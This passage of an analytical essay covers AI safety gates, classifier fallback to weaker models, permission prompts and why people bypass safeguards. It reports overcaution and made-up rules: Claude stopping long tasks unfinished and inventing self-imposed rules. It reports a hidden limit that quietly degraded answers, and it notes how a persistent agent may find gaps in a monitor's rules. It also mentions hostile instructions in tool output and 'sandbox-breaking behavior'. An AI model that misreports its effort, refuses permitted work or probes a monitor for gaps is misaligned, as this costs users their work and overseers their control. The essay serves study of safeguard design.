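If a fixed calculation does the second part, the gate can let a harmful action through only when the true state lies outside C. Shields already work this way when the exact state is known. Soteria's monitor is similar because its rules determine which calls are allowed, so repeating a call doesn't change the result. But if the rules have a gap, an agent that keeps trying may find it.

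Nobody can list every safe command for a coding agent, because it can write new programs. Auto mode's list in step 1 is small and contains tools that can't change anything. It relies on the classifier for the rest. A designer could reduce false interventions by moving frequent safe actions from the classifier to the list one at a time.

### When the gate can't tell two situations apart

In another of Anthropic's examples, a user of a shared computer said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. That job might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up, because the classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools.

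The bound α + β + δ ≥ 1, which limited the boat in the fog, applies here too, with α as the chance of approving the wrong cancellation and β as the chance of refusing the right one. The proof is short. If the two situations look identical to the gate, it must approve both equally often. If they differ by δ, its approval rates can differ by at most δ, so

α ≥ (1 − β) − δ.

Retrying doesn't help unless it gives the gate new information. Asking the user does, because the classifier reads the reply.

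Anthropic accepted this limitation because tool output can contain hostile instructions, and a classifier that never reads it can't follow them. It has since raised δ for some actions in other ways. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, for example, the classifier now receives the current status of the code repository.

Wan and colleagues point out that a gate doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity if it can substitute an action that is safe in both situations. If the computer can pause a job and resume it later, the gate could pause this one until the user confirms the number. Another person would then lose some time because of the mistake, but not their results.

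### Whether substitution escapes the problem

Simplex doesn't let the learned component retry within a single step, because the fallback runs after the first rejection. Wan and colleagues treat Simplex as a special case of their theory in which the learned component never retries.

But the agent can make another proposal at the next step. Their bound for a whole task of T steps is

P(harm) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

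where α_t is the risk that the gate certifies something harmful at step t, and η is the risk that the safety argument for the fallback is wrong. Ten steps at 5% each give a bound of 50%, the same as the worst case for ten retries. Suppose instead that the gate misses one harmful proposal in 1,000, independently, and a bad agent takes 20 steps. With substitution it gets 20 chances, and the risk is 2.0%. With three tries per step it gets 60 chances and the risk is 5.8%, but a task of 60 steps with substitution would be just as risky.

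The more important difference is whether the agent's goal is still unmet afterwards. Archiving old records is enough if the goal was to remove clutter, but if the agent needed disk space and still lacks it, it will probably propose another deletion. A useful fallback reduces the number of dangerous proposals as well as the disruption, while a useless one may lead to as many dangerous proposals as a refusal would. A substituting gate should therefore also count its interventions over the whole session and stop the agent if there are too many.

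Certifying a set helps across steps for the same reason it helps with retries. If the estimate C contains the true state throughout the task with probability at least 1 − Γ, and the rest of the check is a fixed calculation, the bound is Γ + η, however many steps or tries the agent takes. Keeping one estimate reliable for a whole task is difficult, and nobody has a complete model of the state for a coding agent.

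Developers can combine retries with a safe fallback. *Guardian Angels in the Wild* describes planning agents for cars, insulin pumps and homes that repair an unsafe plan a limited number of times and then escalate to a fail-safe. All of this happens before any part of the plan runs, so the repairs do no harm beyond the delay. A software gate could also allow one retry and run a verified fallback after the second rejection. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, fewer than 5% of rejection sequences continued past the first rejection, so this fallback would rarely have been needed. Engineers could then focus on fallbacks for the few jobs that are dangerous to leave half done.

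## Handing a flagged request to a less capable model

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began having a weaker model answer some of the user requests that their checks flag as suspicious. Anthropic started on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards. Only selected organisations can use Mythos 5. At the launch, Anthropic called an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

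### From the classifier to the weaker model

Two help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, describe how the switch works in the company's apps:

1. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check every request. They also check everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch.
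2. If a classifier flags the request, the app runs it again on a less capable model in the same conversation.
3. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes back. Another switch may follow, because the flagged text is still part of the conversation.
5. The weaker model has its own safeguards. If they block the request too, the user gets no answer.

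The weaker model depends on the subject. The table gives the arrangement in October 2026.

| Subject of the request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as virology | Opus 5 answers | No switch | Opus 5 answers |
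| A few tasks in developing frontier language models | An Opus model answers | No switch | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation (copying a model's abilities through its outputs) | May switch | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 is a fallback for some requests and has its own fallback for others. Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long biology projects that could lead to serious harm, so it lets Opus 5 answer biology questions with safeguards like those on Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 is capable enough that its flagged requests also go to a less capable model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, this happens less often than with Fable 5.

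The distillation blocks cover prompts that ask a model to repeat its internal reasoning word for word. Users can still ask why Claude gave a certain answer.

The setting "Switch models when a message is flagged" is on by default. If the user turns it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can revise the message or manually send it to a weaker model. The classifier still runs, so turning off the setting can't weaken the safeguard. By contrast, pilots who switched off Auto GCAS would have lost the protection along with the manoeuvre.

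Anthropic kept the design in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable version. Organisations with legitimate work in these fields can apply to use Mythos.

### One classifier, two responses

When a developer's software calls Claude directly through the API, the same classifier decision produces a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two ways to have the API switch models automatically. The developer can let Anthropic choose the weaker model for each subject, or name up to three models for the API to try in order. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no recommended fallback, so they are still refused when Anthropic chooses the model. This applies to Fable 5 as well, although its help page lists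 distillation among the requests that may switch to another model.

The API returns a refusal as a successful response with nothing in it, so software that only watches for errors won't detect it. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the two numbers diverge.

Products with several agents are harder to configure. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that every request needs its own fallback setting, including requests from subagents, which are helpers that a main agent starts. If a developer forgets the setting on one subagent, a flagged request stops that subagent while the others continue. Even with the setting, only the flagged subagent moves to the weaker model.

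The fallback also needs spare capacity. If the weaker model is overloaded or the developer has used up their allowance for it, the API returns the refusal instead. Suppose a security company's allowance covers 50 fallback requests a minute, and a newly discovered software flaw leads its customers to send 80 a minute that the classifier flags. The API returns refusals for the other 30. Waymo's remote staff similarly received more requests than they could handle during the San Francisco power cut.

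A classifier can flag an answer after the stronger model has started writing it. If the answer is streaming to the user's screen, the weaker model continues from where the stronger one stopped. It doesn't continue half-written commands, because software can't safely run part of a command. The switch can't take back text the user has already read, so the gate has to act before the dangerous part of an answer appears, just as a Simplex monitor has to act while the system is still recoverable.

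#### Who pays for a flagged request

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. It has since started charging for these requests in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, but not in cybersecurity. Anthropic says it did so because charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get past the safeguards, and because these subjects had the fewest false positives as of September 2026.

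At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biology request of 50,000 tokens costs 50 cents even if Fable 5 writes nothing. The user also pays for the weaker model's answer at that model's rate. Anthropic gives a credit for loading the conversation into the second model, so the user doesn't pay for that step twice. For a cybersecurity request of the same length, the user would pay only for the weaker model's answer.

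Anthropic's count of false positives probably leaves out some people who do harmless work. The company counts only requests outside the subjects it means to restrict, and virology is one of those subjects. A vaccine researcher whose request goes to Opus 5 is therefore not counted as a false positive. If the request was harmless, though, rerouting it was a false intervention, and under the current rules the researcher still gets the less capable model's answer.

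### How often requests switch

Figures for Fable 5's fallback rate range from under 5% to nearly 100%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects several of these figures from independent evaluators, who test models on fixed sets of tasks. The figures vary mostly because they count different things.

| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | User sessions with at least one switch, in Anthropic's early data |
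| About 8% | Tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index |
| 9% | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam |
| About 35% | Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks |
| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions put by Vals AI |

These figures can all be right. Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology or cybersecurity and all of them switch, while 1% of the remaining sessions switch by mistake. The overall rate is 3% + 0.97%, or about 4%. A biologist would find Fable 5 almost useless for their work, while most other users would never see a notice.

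A rate per session also looks higher than a rate per request. If each request has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a switch, a session of 20 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one.

Many of the early switches affected harmless requests. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic writes that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and knew this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In August it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, such as understanding symptoms or reading lab results. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

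Anthropic recorded a further drop in blocks with Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). There were about 55% fewer than with Fable 5.1, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these two subjects made up all the blocks, about three quarters of the earlier ones were about cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Blocks could also have fallen because the new safeguards miss more dangerous requests. The only evidence against this in the report is Anthropic's claim that they are as robust as the old ones.

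### What the fallback was worth, and who had answered

Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The two scores allow a direct comparison between substituting and blocking.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the fallback raised the score from 55.56% to 93.18%. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered at least 37.6% of the questions, which means the classifiers flagged at least that share. On the Vals Index, which covers a wider range of work, the fallback made almost no difference, raising the score from 74.92% to 75.14%.

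Exam questions like those in GPQA Diamond may make the fallback model look more capable than it is, because they are short and well defined, and an older model can often answer them. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed, though the diverted tasks may have been harder. If 35% of the tasks had switched models, the combined pass rate would be 21.0%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%, so some of these numbers probably count different tasks.

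Evaluators also had trouble telling which model had answered. When they ran tests through Claude Code, it recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself. A person using Claude Code directly could see a notice, but a program collecting thousands of answers would record them all as Fable 5's unless someone searched the logs. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in its score, so the score measures what a customer receives rather than what Fable 5 can do.

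The API had a similar gap at first. Bricken and colleagues note that if a classifier blocked a streamed request before any text appeared, no event in the stream marked the switch, so developers had to check the usage record at the end. Anthropic's later documentation describes a marker at the start of such an answer. But after a conversation falls back to the weaker model, the API sends later requests straight to that model for about an hour. Those answers don't carry the marker, though they still include the name of the model that wrote them.

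The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since added a fallback option to its testing software. An evaluator can choose up to three substitute models or leave the refusals in the results. Developers who log which model gave each answer can calculate both scores from one set of tests.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that would limit Claude's effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing their chips. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed this in the system card (its technical report on the model). The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

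News accounts disagree on how the limit worked. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* both describe requests going quietly to a weaker model. Fortune, which quotes the system card, reports that Fable 5 still answered, but with reduced effectiveness. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, supports Fortune's version and lists altered prompts, signals that steer the model's behaviour, and extra tuning of its parameters among the possible methods. Few users would have looked in the system card, but it did disclose the restriction, contrary to Engadget's report that the documentation didn't.

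The practice drew strong criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile", as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic dropped the hidden limits and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests in this area would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to remove this category of refusals altogether. The visible fallback addressed the complaint about deception, but not the objection to restricting AI research.

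A hidden limit can do more damage than a visible one, even if the answers are equally poor. Suppose a researcher asks why a training program runs slowly, and the model gives a deliberately weak answer. The researcher may spend days testing bad advice, or conclude that the problem is in their own code. If a notice disclosed the limit, they could ask another model or a colleague within minutes. Anthropic would also learn less about its classifier's mistakes, because users can't report an intervention they don't know about.

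One advantage of hiding the limit is that someone testing the classifier isn't told when it flags a request. Anthropic gives up this advantage by showing a notice for cybersecurity and biology, where it considers the potential harm catastrophic, so secrecy would be hard to justify for AI development alone.

Users grew suspicious again in November, complaining that Claude was leaving tasks unfinished. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage their work, and again called the June limits a mistake. He suggested that during long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them too strictly. Anthropic's tests somewhat support an explanation other than sabotage. In 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open research problems, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment.

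Those tests can't rule out a hidden limit in any particular user's session. Arbus asked users to send their session identifiers so the company could investigate. A gate that shows users a record of every intervention makes most such investigations unnecessary.

### OpenAI's rerouting and its later checks

OpenAI used a similar fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors checked for signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that was less capable at cybersecurity. The company acknowledged that legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, could trigger the switch.

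Two features made mistakes more disruptive. The checks mostly applied to whole accounts, so one misjudgement could affect a developer's later requests. When OpenAI wrote the page, only an early test version of its command-line tool showed a notice, with other versions to follow. API customers could find the responding model in their logs, but a developer using another version of the tool might have noticed only that the answers had got worse.

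Affected users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access programme. OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases. When each request is checked separately, a mistake affects only that request, much as command blending in the robot simulations overrode one robot and left the others alone.

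OpenAI used a different procedure for GPT-5.6. According to its help page in June 2026, some cybersecurity and biology requests go through an additional automated check. If the check passes, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. While waiting, the user may be able to choose GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI states that this control never switches models silently.

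OpenAI no longer switches users to the weaker model automatically, but those who don't want to wait can choose it. This gives users more control, but an agent working overnight may sit idle until someone chooses. OpenAI still uses some account-level checks. After a user sends many potentially risky requests, it can temporarily check everything they send to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests about other subjects.

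### A fallback that nobody has verified

The arrangement looks like Simplex, with the stronger model as the learned component, the classifier as the monitor and the weaker model as the fallback. Staying on the weaker model after a switch is a form of hysteresis that keeps the conversation from alternating between models at every message.

Engineers prove that a standard Simplex fallback is safe, but nobody has proved this of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.2. The case for their safety depends on the weaker claims that they can't help a malicious user as much as the stronger model could and that their own safeguards catch some harmful requests.

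Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 supports the first claim. It reports that the classifiers detect cybersecurity use effectively, and that with the fallback Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Anyone could already use Opus 4.8 directly, so a person whose request falls back to it gains almost nothing new. Whether the substitution is acceptable therefore depends on whether releasing Opus 4.8 was acceptable.

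The safety argument also has to hold separately for each subject and each new fallback model. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered the biology requests that Fable 5 couldn't, but by August the newer Opus 5 had taken over. This gives biologists better answers, but it narrows the capability gap that the safety argument relies on. A designer who upgrades the fallback has to test each new version's dangerous skills.

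Unlike an aircraft, a chatbot can always refuse, and for preventing misuse a refusal is at least as safe as an answer from any model. The purpose of substitution here is therefore to make caution cheaper. Write p for the probability that a request is malicious, M for the harm if the stronger model helps, and c for the cost of intervening against a harmless request. If the fallback adds no risk, intervening is worthwhile when

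pM > (1 − p)c, which means p > c/(c + M).

Suppose M is 10,000, and a harmless user loses 10 from a refusal and 1 from a weaker answer. The classifier should then intervene when p is above about one in 1,000 with refusals, or about one in 10,000 with a fallback. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why Anthropic could release Fable 5 with such broad classifiers.

Handing a request to a less capable model disrupts users' work less than refusing it, so developers flag more requests. If a user loses a tenth as much from a handoff as from a refusal, but a lower threshold makes the classifier flag ten times as many harmless requests, users as a group lose as much as they did with refusals. They get more protection in return, but biologists and security researchers bear most of the loss.

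### Safe completions: training the model to give a limited answer

OpenAI had already tried to make refusals less frequent by changing the model itself. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to answer a request fully if it was acceptable and refuse it otherwise. Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead, teaching the model to help as much as it can without giving details that would make serious harm easier.

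During training, each answer gets a score for helpfulness, h, and a score for safety, s. The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

Suppose someone asks how a dangerous virus spreads between cells. With invented scores, detailed laboratory instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the laboratory methods might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. A refusal can also get a higher reward if it explains the reason and suggests a safe alternative.

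In its own tests, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its earlier model o3 and ran controlled experiments in which the main difference was the safety training. In both comparisons, safe-completion training made answers more helpful and safer, especially for requests that could have either harmless or harmful purposes. The remaining failures were also less severe. The controlled experiments are the better evidence because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

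Unlike a switch to another model, a safe completion needs no second model and lets the user keep the stronger one for the rest of the conversation. However, the same unverified model identifies what is dangerous and writes the limited answer, so one misunderstanding can make both steps fail. A classifier outside the model can catch some of those failures, and OpenAI's later models combine safe completions with such a classifier. A limited answer may also be harder for the user to recognise than a switch, unless the answer includes a note about what was left out.

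## Whether substitution makes people less likely to bypass a gate

A weaker answer or a substitute action usually inconveniences the user less than a refusal, but people might still bypass the gate. The clearest measurements of how often people bypass gates come from gates that stop the work and wait for a person. These measurements show how strong the pressure to keep a system running can get when a gate has no fallback.

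### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code asked the user to approve each potentially risky action. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that many developers skipped the checks because the prompts seriously disrupted their work, even though the option is called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

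The 62% includes people who silenced the prompts only once, and a few heavy users may account for much of the 25%. Some of those sessions probably ran on isolated machines, where skipping the prompts does little harm. The 97% isn't proof of carelessness either, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, is better evidence. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude showed them for approval, though, perhaps because problems are easier to see in a plan than in a line of code.

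Users can also bypass the gate without switching it off, by writing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had such a rule, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A rule for Python is almost as broad as a rule for everything, because a Python program can delete files and start other programs. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either 48% or about 24% of active users had in effect removed the prompt for shell commands.

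Someone who writes a rule like this to stop prompts about running tests may not realise how much else it covers. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches modes.

People frustrated by a gate can also respond by building a better one. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), in which Anthropic's customers describe how they use the feature, includes an example from Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Engineers there hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. So Kai Zhou, an engineer, started building his own gate, which sent each action to a small model that approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person. He shelved the project when auto mode came out.

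### Defeated guards on factory machines

Factories had the problem of bypassed safeguards long before AI agents did. Between 2003 and 2005, German accident insurers investigated why workers disable the protective devices on machines. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes their survey of about 1,000 safety experts and detailed analysis of about 200 machines. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), by three members of the team, reports that the experts estimated, on average, that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%.

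A press release from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, gives the combined 37% as a share of machines, but the researchers give it as a share of devices, which is probably right. The difference matters because one machine can have several devices. If a machine has three, and workers defeat each with an independent probability of 37%, the chance that at least one is defeated is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%.

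Most of the machines with defeated devices were recent models that carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, so old technology was not the main cause. Lüken and colleagues found that workers greatly underestimated the added danger, and that some machines could not do certain jobs unless someone defeated a guard.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a 2020–2022 follow-up survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. This doesn't show that the problem has shrunk since 2006, because the new survey counts machines instead of devices and covers more industries. The estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 39.6%. Both surveys rely on experts' impressions rather than inspections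 of a random sample.

The follow-up survey better shows which safeguards workers tend not to defeat. In it, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as a door that must be shut before the machine will run. Only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which DGUV says generally hinder people less. A light barrier still blocks, since it stops the machine when someone reaches through the beam. Workers tolerate it better because it doesn't interrupt them while they keep their hands out of the beam.

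Respondents said people most often defeat safeguards for troubleshooting (63.3%), setup and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%), which gives more support to substitution. These jobs usually require someone to watch the machine move, which is difficult if opening the door stops it. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise traces much of the tampering to machines that lack a safe way to do this work. A manufacturer could, for example, let the machine run slowly while the door is open. This substitutes low speed for full speed and would let the worker finish the job without defeating the guard. Neither publication measures whether workers tamper less with machines that have such a mode.

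Besides convenience, managers' attitudes may influence whether workers bypass safeguards. At companies where managers had tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% at other companies. Tolerance might have led to more tampering, or managers might have found it easier to overlook tampering where it was already common. Either way, a better fallback won't do much to stop a supervisor from putting the production target first.

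### A fallback that pilots accepted

Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 out of a dive, is the best case for substitution because pilots can switch it off and resisted it at first. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation on air safety, describes "fierce resistance" despite the system's potential to save pilots' lives. It attributes their later trust to extensive interviews and surveys of pilots, the system's visibility and transparency, and repeated redesign.

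In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same count for the period since late 2014. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

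#### How it avoids nuisance activations

The designers of an Air Force collision avoidance system ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing crashes, although preventing crashes was the system's purpose. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the designers put this ranking into practice.

Earlier systems defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but Auto GCAS uses time. Suppose two jets are 1,000 feet above flat ground. One is flying level, and the other is losing 500 feet per second and will hit the ground in two seconds. A height limit high enough to save the diving jet would also interrupt the level one, while a time limit can interrupt only the diving jet.

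The designers set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover, based on tests of pilots' comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety as they pulled up, which helped identify attempts where they pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

Lyons and colleagues found that pilots want a recovery to be both late and aggressive. The two go together because a gentle recovery has to start earlier. As a rough example, take a jet diving at 250 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees. Treat its pull-up as part of a circle, and let one g of the pull offset gravity. The height it loses is then

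v²(1 − cos 30°) / ((n − 1)g),

where v is its speed, n is the strength of the pull in multiples of g, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A 5 g pull, which is what Auto GCAS uses, loses about 213 metres. A 3 g pull loses about 427 metres. At this angle the jet descends 125 metres every second, so the gentler pull has to begin 1.7 seconds sooner. That alone exceeds the 1.5 seconds that pilots will accept. A designer who wanted to spare the pilot a violent manoeuvre would have produced a system that pilots consider a nuisance.

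#### What the pilots said about it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. They identified four main influences on the pilots' trust:

- The system avoided false alarms, which mattered most.
- It had worked reliably in tests.
- Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as the system gets closer to acting, so pilots can anticipate it.
- Rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g is what pilots learn to do themselves.

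The test record supports the pilots' view of its reliability. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 3/1,670, or about 0.2%. That rate covers recoveries that fail, not recoveries that the system starts unnecessarily.

The interviews have two weaknesses as evidence about bypassing. Test pilots know the system much better than ordinary pilots do, and their stated trust may not match how often people switch the system off. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes plans for a field study and a large survey to address the first weakness. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) used interviews to examine trust among Air Force F-16 pilots during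 the study's first year.

#### Substitution or rarity

Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot only rarely and late. If pilots accept it mainly because it rarely intervenes, adding a fallback to a gate that intervenes every day won't make people equally willing to accept that gate.

Useful interventions are rare. According to Air Combat Command, more than 600 F-16s had the software by 2016. If 600 aircraft have flown with it for twelve years, that is 12 saves in 7,200 aircraft-years, or roughly one per 600 aircraft-years. This count excludes unnecessary activations, so the total number of interventions is higher, but in Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons says that the system "does not interfere very often". A busy coding agent, by contrast, can easily face one false intervention a day.

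Substitution does help make such late intervention possible. Earlier collision-avoidance systems mostly gave warnings, which can't help an unconscious pilot and must leave a conscious one enough time to react. If a pilot needs two seconds to respond, the warning must come at least two seconds before the last possible moment, so it will sound in many situations that the pilot would have resolved without help. An automatic recovery can wait until half a second before that moment. Pilots may mind an early warning less than an early takeover, but Lyons and colleagues list false alarms among the reasons warnings were not a good solution.

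Most likely, pilots tolerate Auto GCAS because it rarely interferes, and value it because the substitute manoeuvre saves lives. Comparing it with warnings can't test this, since a warning leaves the pilot in control. Comparing it with blocking wouldn't be useful either, because refusing a pilot's command doesn't pull an aircraft out of a dive.

Most software gates don't get the same timing benefit. A gate that moves a folder to quarantine acts at the same moment as one that blocks the deletion. Quarantine does let someone postpone the final decision for a week, which helps when it's unclear whether the folder should be deleted. For most other actions, substitution has to help by making each intervention less disruptive.

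### A simple model of the daily cost

Availability pressure should grow with the number of actions n, the false-intervention rate q, and the cost c of each false intervention:

daily cost = n × q × c.

Suppose an agent takes 200 harmless actions a day, the gate wrongly intervenes in 0.5% of them, and the user spends ten minutes dealing with each block. The user loses 200 × 0.005 × 10 = 10 minutes a day. If a substitute action takes only two minutes to deal with, the loss falls to two minutes a day. The designer can then make the monitor stricter until the gate wrongly intervenes in 2.5% of harmless actions, at which point the user again loses ten minutes a day.

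All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the irritation of an interruption. Suppose each interruption bothers the user as much as losing another five minutes, whatever the gate does next. The table compares four gates.

| Gate | False interventions per day | Minutes lost per day | Cost including irritation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 0.5% rate | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Substitutes, 0.5% rate | 1 | 2 | 7 |
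| Substitutes, 2.5% rate | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| Blocks, 0.1% rate | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |

With irritation included, the strict substituting gate is much worse than the original blocking gate, even though it wastes no more time. The designer could raise the rate only to about 1.1% while keeping the combined total of lost time and irritation at 15. A blocking gate with a fifth of the errors saves as much time as substitution does and annoys the user less. If engineers must choose between building fallbacks and making the monitor more accurate, improving accuracy may do more to keep the gate switched on, provided the monitor doesn't also miss more harmful actions.

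Auto mode gives some support to this, although it doesn't substitute anything, because it interrupts users less often and lets the agent retry after a denial. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode to end the fatigue that was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks. One of them, Chad Kunsman, had wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks, and now considers auto mode the better choice. Anthropic selected these accounts for its own website. A stronger test would be whether fewer than a quarter of sessions start in bypass mode where auto mode is available, but Anthropic's August post doesn't report this.

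#### Who changes their mind

A person will probably bypass a gate when it is more trouble each day than they think the protection is worth. Suppose the only trouble is lost time, and Ana will put up with one minute a day, Ben with five and Chloe with fifteen. A gate that blocks actions takes up ten minutes a day, so Ana and Ben switch it off. One that substitutes safe actions takes up two, so only Ana does. Substitution changes only Ben's behavior, so its overall effect depends on how many users are like him, which we can't determine from Anthropic's usage figures.

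Persuading people not to bypass the gate can matter more than improving the monitor. Suppose a gate stops 83% of harmful actions when it is on, but a quarter of sessions bypass it. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the gate stops 0.75 × 83%, or about 62% of them. Reducing the bypass rate to 10% raises this to about 75%. If a quarter of sessions still bypassed the gate, the monitor would have to catch 99.6% of the harmful actions it checks to match that.

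The strongest argument for substitution is that it could make people less likely to bypass a gate, but this holds only if people bypass gates less when the gates disrupt their work less. The machine-guard surveys support that assumption indirectly, since workers mostly bypass safeguards that slow or prevent their work.

### How substitution can backfire

#### Stricter thresholds

When an intervention burdens users less, the designer has less reason to avoid it. At the launch of Fable 5, nearly all biology questions went to a weaker model, which shows that a developer with a fallback may accept a very high rate of false interventions for a time.

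A stricter threshold should catch more harmful actions, but it can also cancel out all the time that substitution saves, and the designer may still expect people to be less inclined to bypass the gate. In the cost model, raising the intervention rate to 2.5% leaves the user with no time saved and five interruptions a day instead of one. To prevent this, the designer could set a limit on interventions per day before adding the fallback, much as the designers of Auto GCAS set a limit on early recoveries.

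#### Errors that nobody reports

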